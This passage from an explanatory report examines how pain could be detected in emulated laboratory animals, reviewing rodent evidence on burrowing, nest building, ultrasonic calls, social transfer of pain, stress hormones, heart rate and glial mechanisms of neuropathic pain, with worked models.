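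A modeller who leaves pain systems out of an emulation does not need a good drug model. Li and colleagues note that people born without a working NaV1.7 sodium channel cannot feel pain, so a modeller could reproduce this condition by removing the channel from the emulated nociceptors. Removing the cingulate cortex or the insula would be much cruder, because both regions have other functions. Either way, a negative pain test on the altered animal would not be evidence about an unaltered one.

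Researchers might want to use virtual laboratory animals to develop painkillers, but an emulation without pain would be useless for this. A painkiller trial needs injured animals that don't get the drug. If an emulated mouse can feel pain, running 20 untreated copies to get a more precise average would hurt 20 mice. Researchers could reduce the harm by using fewer copies, choosing the mildest injury that produces a measurable sign, and stopping each untreated copy as soon as the sign is recorded.

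## Burrowing, nest building, calls and companions

Rats and mice dig and build nests even in a laboratory cage, where they already have food and shelter. They tend to do less of both during ongoing pain. Tests based on these activities are difficult to run on an emulated animal because it needs material to dig in and build with.

### Gravel in a tube

To measure burrowing, an experimenter fills a tube with loose material, leaves it in a cage with the animal and later weighs the material the animal has removed. In *Cross-centre replication of suppressed burrowing behaviour as an ethologically relevant pain outcome*, Wodarski, Delaney and colleagues tested whether this method gives consistent results across eight laboratories in four countries, using 249 male rats. Each rat spent an hour alone with a tube 32 cm long, which usually held 2,500 g of gravel or sand. Before any injury, the rats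 removed 1,113 g on average, but individual amounts ranged from nothing to 2,286 g.

The researchers then injected 104 of the rats in one hind paw with complete Freund's adjuvant, which causes lasting inflammation. A day later, these rats removed 374 g less than at baseline, a drop of about a third. The deficit shrank over the next ten days.

Results varied a lot between laboratories. Burrowing fell significantly on the first day in seven of the 11 experiments. The average amount the injected rats burrowed fell by 898 g at the drug company Grünenthal but by only 98 g at Heidelberg University, where the difference from untreated rats could easily have been chance. In most of the experiments, the experimenter could have told from swollen paws which rats had received the injection, although measuring burrowing with a weighing scale leaves little room for bias.

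Zhang, Barakat and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of studies in which burrowing behaviour was assessed*, pooled 33 comparisons in rats with inflammation or a nerve injury. These rats burrowed 1.39 standard deviations less than the controls, a large effect. All the rats were male. There were too few experiments on mice to pool, and the results in mice may differ. In *Deficits in Burrowing Behaviors Are Associated With Mouse Models*, mice burrowed less after a nerve injury but not with inflammation, where the rat evidence is strongest.

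An animal with a sore paw may dig less because digging hurts. Li and colleagues suggest instead that lasting pain disrupts the brain circuits behind motivation, so the animal is less inclined to do anything optional. Wodarski's team cites a study of nerve-injured rats in which burrowing did not correlate with sensitivity to touch, which suggests that tenderness does not fully explain the reduced burrowing.

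### Scoring a nest

For a nest test, the experimenter gives a mouse a 5 cm square of pressed cotton before dark and scores the result the next morning. On the usual scale, 1 means the mouse has barely touched the cotton, 3 means it has shredded most of the cotton without making a nest, and 5 means it has built a nest with high walls. *Robustness of a multivariate composite score when evaluating distress of animal models* adds a score of 6 for a perfect crater, a nest whose wall is higher than the curled-up mouse around more than 90% of the nest's circumference.

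Mice that have just had surgery often build worse nests. In *Refining pain management in mice by comparing multimodal analgesia and NSAID monotherapy*, males and females had lower nest scores than untreated mice in the first six hours after brain surgery, and many of the females still did the next day. Mice that received the anaesthetic and painkillers without surgery built normal nests, so the drugs alone can't explain the drop.

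But *A buprenorphine depot formulation provides effective sustained post-surgical analgesia for 72 h* found almost no change in nest building after an operation that sounds at least as painful, in which surgeons cut through the thigh bone. Median nest scores stayed between 4.5 and 5 at 24, 48 and 72 hours. Yet in 8 of 20 cages of males, the mice did not explore at all on the first day. All the mice had received painkillers, which may have been enough to preserve nest building. The mice also lived in pairs, and the researchers scored one nest per cage, so the fitter mouse may have built most of it.

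*Grimace scale, burrowing, and nest building for the assessment of post-surgical pain* (Aulehner, Leenaars and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the wider evidence from surgery. Painkillers changed the grimace score in seven of the eight mouse studies that checked and burrowing in five of six, but nest building in only three of seven. Nest building is therefore the weakest of the three measures for telling whether a painkiller has worked.

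### Watching the whole cage

Newer systems record an animal's behaviour in its home cage day and night, with no person in the room. *WERF Endometriosis Phenome and Biobanking Harmonisation Project for Experimental Models* (Dodds, Fattori and colleagues, 2025) describes one kind that tracks each animal by microchip. Others use video. Li and colleagues report that the time rodents spent hanging from the cage, measured by a program called HomeCageScan, fell in several kinds of chronic pain and recovered with painkillers.

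An emulation would make this kind of monitoring very easy, because nobody would need to fit a chip or train a program to recognise a mouse. The researcher would still have to work out why the animal had become less active.

### Sick, drowsy or frightened

Animals also stop burrowing and let their nests fall apart when they are infected, sedated or stressed. Wodarski and colleagues acknowledge that burrowing is not specific to pain, and *Repeated TRPA1 Blockade Reduces Nociception and Neuroinflammation in a Relapsing–Remitting Mouse Model* treats nest building as a sign of general well-being for the same reason.

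The usual reply is that painkillers bring the behaviour back. In the rat experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled, anti-inflammatory drugs improved burrowing by 0.79 standard deviations. As with the lame chickens, though, these drugs may have helped by reducing inflammation, which would have made the rats feel less ill. This is harder to argue for pregabalin, which improved burrowing by 1.01 standard deviations, and morphine, which improved it by 0.64. Morphine worked in rats with nerve injuries, which are less likely than inflammation to make an animal ill. Sedation can't explain these results either, since it should make a rat dig less. The opioid tramadol had no significant effect, perhaps because drowsiness cancelled out the relief.

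Burrowing probably reflects pain to some extent, at least in male rats. An emulation with no immune system can't be ill in the ordinary sense, which rules out one other explanation for reduced burrowing. But almost any error in the model would also reduce burrowing. A rat with badly modelled shoulders or a faulty body clock would leave gravel in the tube, as a rat in pain does. The researcher should first check that an uninjured copy digs about as much as living rats do.

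Copying would also remove the large differences between individuals. *Comparison of Burrowing and Stimuli-Evoked Pain Behaviors as End-Points in Rat Models* found that burrowing varied much more between groups of rats than sensitivity to pressure did, so burrowing experiments on living rats need more animals. But 49 of Wodarski's 249 rats removed less than 500 g at baseline, and copies of an emulation of one of these rats might all burrow too little for the test to detect a drop caused by pain.

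### Building the virtual cage

The first problem is simulating the gravel. If each stone is a 4 mm sphere as dense as quartz, 2,500 g is about 28,000 stones. Physics engines, the programs that calculate how simulated objects move and collide, are usually set up for animal bodies with a few dozen jointed parts. Separate engineering software for sand and gravel can handle this many pieces, but someone would have to connect it to the animal's body and run it for an hour of simulated time. The virtual rat described earlier would also need changes, because its paws can touch only the floor and would pass through the stones.

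Mice are easier, because experimenters often fill their tubes with food pellets. A typical mouse test uses 200 g, which is only about 67 pellets at 3 g each. The pellets must not count as food, though, or a mouse might empty the tube because it is hungry.

Nesting material is harder to simulate than gravel. A mouse pulls cotton apart with its teeth and paws, and the loose fibres tangle and hold up the nest walls. Physics engines can simulate cloth and string, but realistic tearing and tangling are much more difficult. Long strips of paper, which some laboratories use instead of cotton, would be easier because the mouse doesn't need to shred them.

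The mouse also needs a reason to build, and warmth is an obvious one. Suppose that the mouse loses heat at a rate of

heat loss = c × (body temperature − room temperature)

where c is lower inside a nest. With a body at 37°C and a room at 22°C, the difference is 15 degrees. A nest that halves c saves the mouse as much heat as raising the room to 29.5°C would. If the room is already at 30°C, the difference is only 7 degrees and the nest saves less than half as much. An emulated mouse in a warm virtual room might therefore build a poor nest without being in any pain. If the room has no temperature at all, or the mouse has no sense of cold, a nest makes no difference to how warm it feels.

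Both tests also depend on the time of day. Mice are most active at night, so the virtual cage needs a light-dark cycle that reaches the emulation's body clock through its eyes. A nest test takes a whole night, and Wodarski's rats had up to three days of training and three of baseline tests before the ten days of testing. An emulation would need the training only once, because every copy could start from a state saved afterwards.

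### Simpler tasks

A modeller could avoid most of this work with a simpler task. The table compares some possibilities.

| Task | What the physics must handle | Evidence in living animals |
|---|---|---|
| Emptying a tube of gravel | About 28,000 stones | Good in male rats, though it varies between laboratories |
| Emptying a tube of food pellets | About 67 pellets | Fairly good in mice after surgery |
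| Building a cotton nest | Fibres that tear and tangle | Mixed |
| Carrying new material to an existing nest | One or two soft objects | Promising but limited |
| Hanging from the cage | Fixed bars and paws that can grip | Promising in several kinds of chronic pain |
| Pressing a button that adds a gram to a counter | Almost nothing | None |

Pressing a button would be the easiest behavior to simulate, but it would change what the test measures. Rodents dig without being rewarded, and pain seems to make them less inclined to do it. A mouse has no such inclination to press a button, so the programmer would have to reward it, and the test would then measure how the mouse weighs pain against the reward.

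Carrying material to a nest is a better substitute because mice already do it. Researchers give a new piece of material to a mouse that has a nest and time how long the mouse takes to add it. In Aulehner's review, four of the five studies that used this test found that surgery affected nest building. Hanging would be easier still to simulate. Whichever task the modeller chooses, researchers should first run the same simplified version on living mice, with and without an injury and a painkiller.

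Burrowing and nest building work as pain indicators in an embodied emulation if the animal has the right material, surroundings and body. Neither can be used in a brain-only emulation, because the score depends on thousands of small movements, each responding to what the last one did to the gravel or cotton, and no motor command corresponds to a nest score of 4. Macaques don't dig burrows or build nests, so an emulated macaque would need tests based on what macaques normally do, such as foraging and grooming each other.

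### Cries and ultrasound

Animals in pain sometimes cry out. Li and colleagues describe tests in which an experimenter raises an electric current step by step until a rodent jumps or cries. The current at that point measures the rodent's sensitivity. A cry during a shock, like a paw withdrawal, can be a reflex.

Rats and mice also make ultrasonic calls, which are too high for people to hear. Rats call at about 22 kilohertz when they sense danger and at higher frequencies during play, so researchers hoped that recording these calls might reveal how bad an animal felt. Wallace, Norbury and Rice (2005) tested this idea in *Ultrasound vocalisation by rodents does not correlate with behavioural measures of persistent pain*. The animals showed other signs of lasting pain, but their ultrasonic calls did not correlate with those signs.

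Staying quiet during lasting pain makes some sense for a small prey animal. A sudden cry might startle an attacker or warn a relative, but hours of calling about a sore paw would mostly help a predator find the animal. An emulated mouse, like a living one, could therefore be in lasting pain while silent.

An emulation would need lungs and a larynx to produce a sound, and for ultrasound the modeller would also have to simulate the jet of air that makes the whistle. Reading the motor commands would be much simpler. The motor neurons of the larynx are in the brainstem, so even a brain-only emulation could have them. The muscles that push the air out get their commands through the spinal cord, but the researcher could instead read the brainstem's signal to breathe out hard. If the larynx is commanded to tighten at the same moment, the animal is probably trying to call. The researcher could then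 play a recorded call to any companion. This method would work for cries during a shock, but ultrasonic calls fail as a test for lasting pain in living rodents, so there is little reason to use them for that purpose in an emulation.

### A cage mate in pain

Mice respond to pain in other mice. *Social Modulation of Pain as Evidence for Empathy in Mice* (Langford, Crager and colleagues, 2006) describes experiments on pairs of mice, using the same acetic acid injection as the grimace study. A mouse writhed more if the other mouse was also writhing, but only if they were cage mates. Cage mates also tended to writhe at the same time. Mice that had watched a cage mate in pain pulled away from heat sooner. The effect on writhing disappeared when the mice couldn't see each other, but not when the researchers blocked their hearing or smell.

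In *Anterior cingulate inputs to nucleus accumbens control the social transfer of pain and analgesia*, Smith, Asada and Malenka (2021) let a healthy mouse spend an hour with one that had an inflamed paw. The healthy mouse was then more sensitive to pressure for several hours, although its own paws were uninjured. When both mice had inflamed paws but only one received morphine, the other became less sensitive too. Silencing the connection from the anterior cingulate cortex to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, prevented both effects.

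Neither experiment shows that the bystander feels the other mouse's pain, although Langford's team called its result evidence of empathy. A mouse that sees or smells another in trouble may simply become tense and more alert to threats, which could make it react faster to heat. The spread of relief is harder to explain this way, though an injured mouse might relax beside a calm companion.

The bystander is useful for testing an emulation because it has no injury. In most of the tests so far, the modeller decides how strongly the nociceptors fire, which affects the result. The bystander's extra sensitivity has to come from how the emulated brain processes the sight, sound or smell of another animal. If an emulated mouse showed this sensitivity, and lost it when the researcher silenced the same connection that Smith's team silenced, that would be good evidence that the model's pain circuits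 work as a mouse's do.

The modeller can't simulate just one sense. Sight mattered most in Langford's experiment, but Monique Smith, the first author of the 2021 study, found in other work that bedding from mice in pain was enough to make other mice more sensitive to pain. The virtual cage would have to include smells, and someone would have to find out which chemicals the mice were responding to. The emulated mouse also needs plasticity or a preserved memory of its cage mate, because a stranger did not have the same effect.

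### Scripted and emulated companions

The companion could be a script that replays the movements, calls and smells of a living mouse with an inflamed paw. This is enough to test the bystander if the signals are realistic, which researchers can check by presenting the same virtual companion to living mice. Since the script has no nervous system, the test doesn't require injuring a companion that might feel pain. A second script made from a healthy mouse would be the control.

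A scripted mouse would carry on as before if the emulated mouse sniffed it or lay down beside it, and an hour of this might disturb the emulated mouse more than its injury. A trained controller, like those that copy limping rats, could react to the emulated mouse's position and still have no nociceptors. But to test whether two mice in pain affect each other, as in Langford's synchronised writhing or relief that passes between two injured mice, both animals would have to be emulations.

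If a researcher compares four conditions with an emulated pair in each, the experiment involves eight animals that might be in pain or distress, instead of four with scripted companions. But there is a welfare case for a companion as well as a scientific one. Mice and rats are social, and Wodarski's rats learned to burrow in pairs before they took the test alone. An emulated mouse kept by itself for weeks might burrow less because it is isolated, and if it can feel anything, the isolation itself could harm it. A responsive companion without nociceptors would reduce that risk without adding a second animal that might be in pain.

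## Stress hormones, heart rate and immune signals

A mouse that has just had surgery may move, groom and sit normally while its heart beats faster than usual. Measurements from inside the body can therefore detect pain that someone watching the cage would miss. These measurements depend on glands, blood vessels and damaged tissue, which a brain-only emulation lacks. Many of these organs also send signals back to the brain.

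### The stress hormone loop

The main stress hormone in rats and mice is corticosterone. Macaques and people mostly produce cortisol instead. *Paraventricular Hypothalamic Mechanisms of Chronic Stress Adaptation* describes how the brain and glands control it:

1. Neurons in the paraventricular nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus, release corticotropin-releasing hormone (CRH) into small blood vessels that lead to the pituitary gland.
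2. CRH makes the pituitary release another hormone, ACTH, into the general circulation.
3. ACTH makes the outer layer of the adrenal glands, which sit above the kidneys, produce corticosterone or cortisol.
4. This hormone helps the body mobilise energy. It also reduces its own release, partly by acting on the brain and the pituitary.

Stress can activate CRH neurons within seconds, but the corticosterone feedback that reduces their activity can take more than an hour. In *Stress experience and hormone feedback tune distinct components*, Kim, Han and Iremonger (2019) recorded CRH neurons in 64 mice while playing five minutes of loud white noise. Activity peaked about five seconds after the noise began. In eight mice, average corticosterone rose from 33.5 nanograms per millilitre of blood before the noise to 147.5 half an hour after it. When the researchers injected corticosterone into mice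 that could not make their own, the resting activity of the CRH neurons began to fall after about 40 minutes and differed significantly from that of untreated mice after 80 minutes.

Corticosterone also rises and falls without any stress. Walker and Romanò (2022), in *Fast dynamics in the HPA axis*, report that it comes in pulses about an hour apart in rodents, and that cortisol pulses in people are one to three hours apart. The size of the pulses follows a daily rhythm. If a researcher samples an injured animal at the top of a pulse and an uninjured one at the bottom, the difference may be unrelated to the injury.

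### Noise, novelty and defeat

The noise raised corticosterone more than fourfold in Kim's mice without injuring them. Exercise and mating also raise it, and *Arginine vasopressin* lists restraint, low blood sugar and infection among the triggers of the hormone loop. *Adolescent but not adult-born neurons are critical for susceptibility* tested for a corticosterone response by putting a mouse in a clean, brightly lit cage for 30 minutes.

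*Denial of Reward in the Neonate Shapes Sociability and Serotonergic Activity* found that corticosterone rose by 750% to 980% in rats that had lost a confrontation with another rat. Pain could explain part of that rise if the rats were bitten, but it can't explain the response to a noise or a new cage. High corticosterone is weak evidence of pain unless the researcher has ruled out other kinds of stress.

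### Reading the CRH neurons

A brain-only emulation can't produce corticosterone, but if it includes the paraventricular nucleus, a researcher can read the activity of its CRH neurons. These neurons signal the pituitary gland to start the hormonal stress response, so reading their activity is similar to reading the motor commands sent to a muscle.

In *Hypothalamic CRH neurons represent physiological memory of positive and negative experience*, Füzesi, Rasiah and colleagues (2023) took similar readings from living mice. They gave mice ten shocks to the feet in an unfamiliar box. When the mice returned to the box the next day, their CRH neurons were more active than they had been there before the shocks. The neurons also became more active when mice entered a new box where nothing bad happened. Hazelnut spread made the neurons less active, and their activity was still below its earlier level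 when the mice returned a day later to the box where they had been given the spread.

The activity of CRH neurons may therefore distinguish reward from aversion better than corticosterone levels do. Mating raises corticosterone although it is rewarding, whereas the neurons became less active in response to the one reward in this experiment. Their activity still doesn't distinguish pain from fear. *Modulating reward and aversion* describes an experiment in which it rose sharply while mice fled from a predator threat and returned to normal once the mice were safe.

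If an emulated mouse's CRH neurons are active in a room where it was once hurt, the mouse may be remembering the injury rather than feeling it. Over three days of visits to the shock box, Füzesi's mice froze less and less, but their CRH neurons and corticosterone responded as strongly as on the first day.

### Leaving out the return signal

Kim's team also gave some mice metyrapone, a drug that stops the adrenal glands from making corticosterone, so that the hormone could not feed back to the brain. These mice responded to the noise almost exactly as untreated mice did. When the noise came again two hours later, the response fell to 57% of its original size in the metyrapone mice and 46% in the untreated mice, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

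The two groups differed between the noises, when CRH activity stayed at or below its starting level in every untreated mouse and at or above it in the mice on metyrapone. A brain-only emulation could therefore respond correctly to a sudden injury but have too much CRH activity in a test lasting several hours.

An invented example shows how this could look like pain. Suppose that

CRH activity = drive − 0.05 × corticosterone

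and that the glands eventually produce 10 units of corticosterone for each unit of CRH activity. Activity then settles at two-thirds of the drive. If the drive is 9 in an uninjured mouse and 15 in an injured one, their activity settles at 6 and 10. In an emulation without corticosterone, the figures are 9 and 15. The uninjured emulation is now almost as active as the injured living mouse. Comparing it with an injured copy would avoid that mistake, but the difference between the copies would be 6 instead of 4, so the injury would seem to have a larger effect than it should.

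A longer absence of corticosterone also changes the neurons. *The Hypothalamic-Pituitary-Adrenal Axis* reports that removing an animal's adrenal glands makes the paraventricular nucleus produce and release more of its signalling hormones, both at rest and under stress. *Gene Regulation System of Vasopressin and Corticotoropin-Releasing Hormone* reports that the CRH gene becomes more active after the operation and less active when the animal receives replacement hormone. An emulation that modelled gene activity but not corticosterone might become less like a living mouse every day.

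A modeller could calculate corticosterone from the CRH readout and feed it back into the brain, but the hormone has to reach the right cells. In *The Arcuate Nucleus*, researchers blocked corticosterone receptors in groups of four rats. Blocking them in the arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus raised corticosterone within 10 minutes. Blocking them in the paraventricular nucleus, where the CRH neurons are, did not raise it until 80 minutes. A model that supplied corticosterone only to the CRH neurons would probably leave out the faster route.

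### Heart rate after surgery

The vagus nerve runs from the brainstem and slows the heart, while sympathetic nerves leave through the spinal cord and speed it up. Their balance also affects heart rate variability, which is how much the gap between beats changes. For example, gaps of 90, 100 and 110 milliseconds and gaps of 98, 100 and 102 milliseconds both average 100 milliseconds, or 600 beats a minute, but their standard deviations are 10 and 2 milliseconds.

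In *Assessment of post-laparotomy pain in laboratory mice by telemetric recording*, Arras, Rettich and colleagues (2007) implanted transmitters in mice and let them recover for eight weeks. They then made a small cut in the abdomen and tied off one sperm duct. In the eight mice that received no painkiller, heart rate rose and its variability fell for 24 hours, although the researchers found no sign of pain in their posture, coat or movements. These mice were about as active as usual, so exertion doesn't explain the faster heartbeat. In mice that received carprofen or flunixin, a similar drug, heart rate was back to normal by the end of the first day.

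This is good evidence that heart rate can reveal mild pain after surgery, but only under very quiet conditions. The mice lived alone in familiar cages, and no one entered the room except for necessary checks. Arras and colleagues suggest that another study may have missed the effect because it put mice in new cages after surgery. Drugs can also affect the results, since flunixin lowered heart rate variability even in mice that had no surgery. As with the anaesthetised patients mentioned earlier, a faster heartbeat can be a response to nociception without felt pain.

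A brain-only emulation with a brainstem could produce the commands to the heart, but the missing return signal would distort them. Sensors in the large arteries fire faster when blood pressure rises, and the brainstem responds by slowing the heart. This is called the baroreflex. Suppose that

heart rate command = 500 + 5 × (40 − F)

where F is the sensors' firing rate in pulses per second. At a normal F of 40, the command is 500 beats a minute. If the model has no sensors, F is zero and the command is 700. The brainstem would respond as if blood pressure had collapsed, and a researcher might mistake this for severe pain. A brain-only emulation therefore needs an artificial signal that represents normal blood pressure.

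### Markers that exist only in the body

The table shows which parts of each response a brain could produce without a body. Cytokines are signalling proteins released by immune cells and damaged tissue.

| Marker | How the brain affects it | What a brain-only emulation could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Corticosterone | CRH neurons act through the pituitary and adrenal glands | CRH neuron activity |
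| Heart rate and variability | The vagus nerve slows the heart and sympathetic nerves speed it up | Brainstem commands, given a normal pressure signal |
| Blood pressure | Sympathetic nerves narrow blood vessels | The command to narrow them, but no pressure |
| Pupil size | Midbrain neurons narrow the pupil and sympathetic nerves widen it | The command to narrow it and part of the command to widen it |
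| Temperature | The hypothalamus adjusts heat production and blood flow to the skin | Commands to make or save heat, but no temperature |
| Body weight | The brain affects eating and activity | No equivalent |
| Cytokines from a wound | Nerves and stress hormones can raise or lower their release | No equivalent |

Blood pressure and pupil size respond quickly to harmful stimuli, but neither is specific to pain. *Stress in the social context* reports that social defeat also changes blood pressure, as well as body temperature, in rodents. Timing also matters. *Whole body vibration, an alternative for exercise to improve recovery from surgery?* recorded blood pressure, heart rate and temperature with implanted transmitters, but only from the second day after surgery. In Arras's mice, most of the change in heart rate was over by then.

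Pupils widen during excitement and in dim light, so the brightness in a virtual room has to stay constant. Painkillers are a poor check on this marker in mice because morphine widens their pupils, although it narrows people's.

Temperature was not very useful in Arras's experiment because it mostly rose by no more than half a degree, and it also rose in mice given carprofen. Body weight was more informative. The untreated mice ate less for two days and weighed less for three, while mice on painkillers did not lose a significant amount. But a painkiller can also cause weight loss. Sturman and colleagues found that mice on buprenorphine and meloxicam weighed less for three days after surgery than mice on meloxicam alone. The drop was about 5%. The mice on both drugs were also unusually active four hours after surgery, a known side effect of opioids.

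If an emulated animal has a body with an energy store, a researcher could calculate its weight from the energy it eats and uses. This would test whether the emulated brain reduces feeding after an injury. A brain-only emulation has no body weight, and reading its commands to eat would measure appetite instead.

Cytokines are even less accessible. TNF-α, IL-1β and IL-6 are among the substances from injured tissue that sensitise nociceptors (Li et al.). Infection also raises cytokines, so high levels do not show that an animal is in pain. If a modeller scheduled their release, as in the formalin test, measuring them would only reproduce that schedule. A cytokine test therefore requires a model of the wound.

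### Joining a hormone model to a brain

Researchers have modelled the hormone loop for decades. *Mathematical Modelling of Hypothalamus-Pituitary-Adrenal Axis Dynamics* (2023) starts its history of these models with a 1994 computer model and includes a later one that links the loop to inflammatory cytokines. The "minimal model" in *Stability and Hopf bifurcation analysis for the hypothalamic-pituitary-adrenal axis model with memory* (2016) has three equations, one each for CRH, ACTH and free cortisol.

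A model published in September 2026 is a useful example because it leaves a clear place for a brain. Lombard, Upton and colleagues (2026), in *Regulation of ultradian pulsatility and stress responses in the human hypothalamic–pituitary–adrenal axis*, fitted it to a day of blood samples from ten healthy people. In the model,

ACTH production = Φ / (1 + (C/K)^m)

where Φ is the drive from the hypothalamus, C is the cortisol level about 22 minutes earlier, K is the cortisol level that halves production, and m sets how sharply cortisol acts. If m is 2 and C is twice K, production falls to a fifth of Φ. Because the feedback arrives late, cortisol overshoots before ACTH falls, then drops too far before ACTH recovers. The result is a pulse about every two and a half hours.

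Researchers disagree about the origin of these pulses. *Origin of ultradian pulsatility in the hypothalamic–pituitary–adrenal axis* (Walker, Terry and Lightman, 2010) showed that delayed feedback between the pituitary and adrenal glands was enough to produce them. *Modeling pulsativity in the hypothalamic–pituitary–adrenal hormonal axis* (Churilov and Milton, 2022) presents a rival model in which they arise in the pituitary even without a delay. Both explanations place the source outside the brain, and Lombard and colleagues note that sheep keep producing pulses after surgeons disconnect the hypothalamus from the pituitary, so an emulated brain might not produce the same rhythm. However, Walker and Romanò cite an experiment in which pieces of macaque hypothalamus kept in a dish released CRH in bursts, so an emulated macaque's CRH neurons should probably do the same.

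To connect this model to an emulated brain, a modeller would replace Φ with the output of the brain's CRH neurons. Because Φ has arbitrary units, the modeller would first need to know how much ACTH a given firing rate produces, which would have to be measured. The timing of the output also matters. When Lombard and colleagues simulated heart surgery, changing only the shape of the stress signal produced one large cortisol surge, a smaller surge followed by pulses, or continuing pulses at a raised level. These simulations were meant to match patients' responses only in outline.

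Arthur Guyton and colleagues published a large model of the circulation in 1972, and Mauro Ursino published a detailed model of the baroreflex in 1998. Such models usually represent the brainstem with a few equations. Of the models covered here, the closest to a neural model of the hormone loop is Füzesi's network of 100 simplified CRH neurons, which learns to respond to a place but doesn't include glands.

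It is unclear whether anyone has connected a full hormone or baroreflex model to a large brain simulation. Walker and Romanò say neural models are lacking partly because biologists know so little about what makes CRH neurons release their hormone in pulses. Zanichelli and colleagues include hormones among the signals that an embodied emulation must feed into the brain, but most current models cannot respond to them.

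### Does pain need a body to feel bad?

In 1884, the psychologist William James argued that emotions are feelings of changes in the body, and that fear without a racing heart or trembling would hardly be fear. The same argument could apply to pain. An emulation that detects an injury but has no pounding heart, stress hormones or inflammation might lack part of what makes pain unpleasant. If so, a brain-only emulation could suffer less than the original animal, even if it copied the brain perfectly.

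People with reduced bodily feedback are some evidence against the strong version of this argument. In 1966, George Hohmann interviewed 25 men with spinal cord injuries and found that those with higher injuries, who had lost more sensation from the body, reported a greater loss of fear and anger. But in 1988, Kathleen Chwalisz, Ed Diener and Dennis Gallagher found that people with spinal cord injuries still reported intense emotions. Many also have severe pain, sometimes in parts of the body where they can't feel touch. Stress hormones do not seem necessary for pain either. In Addison's disease, the adrenal glands produce too little cortisol, yet patients often have pain in the abdomen, muscles or joints.

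None of these patients has lost all bodily feedback. A person with a spinal injury still has a vagus nerve, sensation in the face and hormones in the blood. The evidence suggests that pain can be unpleasant when any one of these channels is missing, but it doesn't show that this would hold if all of them were missing. Most of the patients also had years of normal feedback before they lost part of it. An emulation copied from an adult animal might keep the effects of such experience in its connections, while one built from an average wiring diagram might not.

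An emulation would allow a more direct test. A researcher could give the same paw injury to two copies of an embodied mouse, one with normal bodily feedback and one whose brain receives the feedback of a body at rest. If both copies pulled the paw away equally fast but the second learned less strongly to avoid the room where it was injured, bodily feedback would contribute to how aversive the injury was or to how well the mouse remembered it.

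## Chronic pain without glia and immune cells

For weeks after a nerve injury, a rat may pull its paw away from a touch that would not bother a healthy rat. This is a sign of neuropathic pain, which comes from damage to the nervous system. In animals, this pain depends partly on cells other than neurons, such as glia and immune cells. Most brain models leave these cells out, so an emulated rat might respond normally to a pinch or a burn but never develop this kind of chronic pain.

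### The other cells in the pain pathway

Glia are the cells that support, insulate and protect neurons. Microglia are immune cells that live in the brain and spinal cord, where they react to damage by multiplying and changing shape. Astrocytes surround synapses and take up the transmitter and potassium that neurons release. *The neuropathic pain triad* (Scholz and Woolf, 2007) also lists Schwann cells, which wrap the fibres in a nerve, and satellite cells, which surround the cell bodies in the dorsal root ganglia. T cells, which travel in the blood and fight infection, can enter the spinal cord after a nerve injury and, like microglia, change how neurons respond to touch.

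### From a damaged nerve to weaker inhibition

Researchers have worked out one route in detail, mostly in male rats and mice:

1. Injured sensory neurons release a protein called CSF1, which activates microglia in the spinal cord.
2. The microglia make more P2X4 receptors. These respond to ATP, a molecule that cells use for energy and also release as a signal.
3. ATP acts on the receptors, and the microglia release a protein called BDNF.
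4. BDNF acts on neurons in lamina I, the outermost layer of the dorsal horn. These neurons lose KCC2, a protein that pumps chloride out of the cell.
5. Chloride builds up inside the neurons. The inhibitory transmitters GABA and glycine work by opening chloride channels, so they now inhibit less, or even excite.

*Why sex matters* (Wlaschin, Hareendran and Le Pichon, 2021) describes the first step. The type of damage may also matter. *Microgliosis in the Spinal Dorsal Horn Early After Peripheral Nerve Injury* associates the early reaction of microglia with damage to the Aβ touch fibres, so if a modeller damaged only the pain fibres, the microglia might not react as they do in a living animal.

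*P2X4 receptors induced in spinal microglia gate tactile allodynia after nerve injury* (Tsuda and colleagues, 2003) provides the evidence for the second step. P2X4 receptor levels rose 5.4-fold in the rats' spinal cords on the side of the nerve injury, according to *Abstract & Commentary*, a summary of the study for clinicians. Blocking the receptors reversed the rats' sensitivity to touch but did not change how uninjured animals reacted to acute pain. *P2X4 receptors and neuropathic pain* reports that healthy rats became sensitive to touch when researchers injected stimulated microglia around their spinal cords, so the microglia can produce the sensitivity without a nerve injury.

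Coull, Beggs and colleagues (2005), in *BDNF from microglia causes the shift in neuronal anion gradient*, linked microglia to the neurons' chloride balance through BDNF. BDNF alone shifted this balance as stimulated microglia did, and blocking its receptor, TrkB, reversed both the shift and the sensitivity. *Spinal mechanisms of neuropathic pain* notes that an antibody used to block this signal may also capture a related protein, NT4. However, *Neuropathic pain; what we know and what we should do about it* reports that interfering RNA aimed at BDNF itself had the same effect as the antibody. It also reports that reducing KCC2 in uninjured rats caused signs of neuropathic pain, and that restoring KCC2 in injured animals removed them.

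### The chloride calculation

The Nernst equation gives the voltage at which chloride has no net tendency to flow into or out of a neuron. This is its reversal potential:

reversal potential = −(RT/F) × ln(chloride outside / chloride inside)

R is the gas constant, T is the temperature in kelvin and F is the Faraday constant. At 37°C, RT/F is 26.7 mV. Suppose the fluid outside the neuron contains 130 millimoles of chloride per litre (mM) and the fluid inside contains 6 mM. The reversal potential is then −26.7 × ln(130/6), or about −82 mV. If the chloride inside rises to 15 mM, the reversal potential becomes −26.7 × ln(130/15), or about −58 mV.

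Open chloride channels pull a neuron's voltage towards this value. Take a neuron that rests at −65 mV and fires at −50 mV, as in the morphine example, with a resting conductance of 10 nS. Suppose that inhibitory cells open another 10 nS of chloride channels. A touch opens 5 nS of excitatory channels, which pull the voltage towards zero, and a pinch opens 10 nS. The voltage then settles at

V = (10 × (−65) + 10 × E + g × 0) / (20 + g)

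where E is the chloride reversal potential and g is the excitatory conductance.

| Input (conductances invented) | 6 mM chloride inside | 15 mM chloride inside |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition only | −73.5 mV, silent | −61.5 mV, silent |
| Inhibition and touch | −58.8 mV, silent | −49.2 mV, fires |
| Inhibition and pinch | −49.0 mV, fires | −41.0 mV, fires more strongly |

The extra chloride lets a touch fire a neuron that previously fired only when the skin was pinched. Inhibition still has some effect, because the same touch would take the neuron to −43.3 mV if no chloride channels were open. In a real neuron, bicarbonate also passes through these channels and makes the reversal potential somewhat less negative. *Synaptic Conversion of Chloride-Dependent Synapses in Spinal Nociceptive Circuits* (Cooper and Przebinda, 2011) derives a correction that covers both ions.

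Prescott, Sejnowski and De Koninck (2006), in *Reduction of anion reversal potential subverts the inhibitory control of firing rate*, studied the effect in a much more detailed model of a lamina I neuron, with 60 compartments for its dendrites. They set the reversal potential by hand, starting from a normal value of −70 mV. Inhibition was somewhat weaker at −65 and −60 mV, and at −55 mV it no longer reduced the firing rate. At −50 and −45 mV, it made the neuron fire faster.

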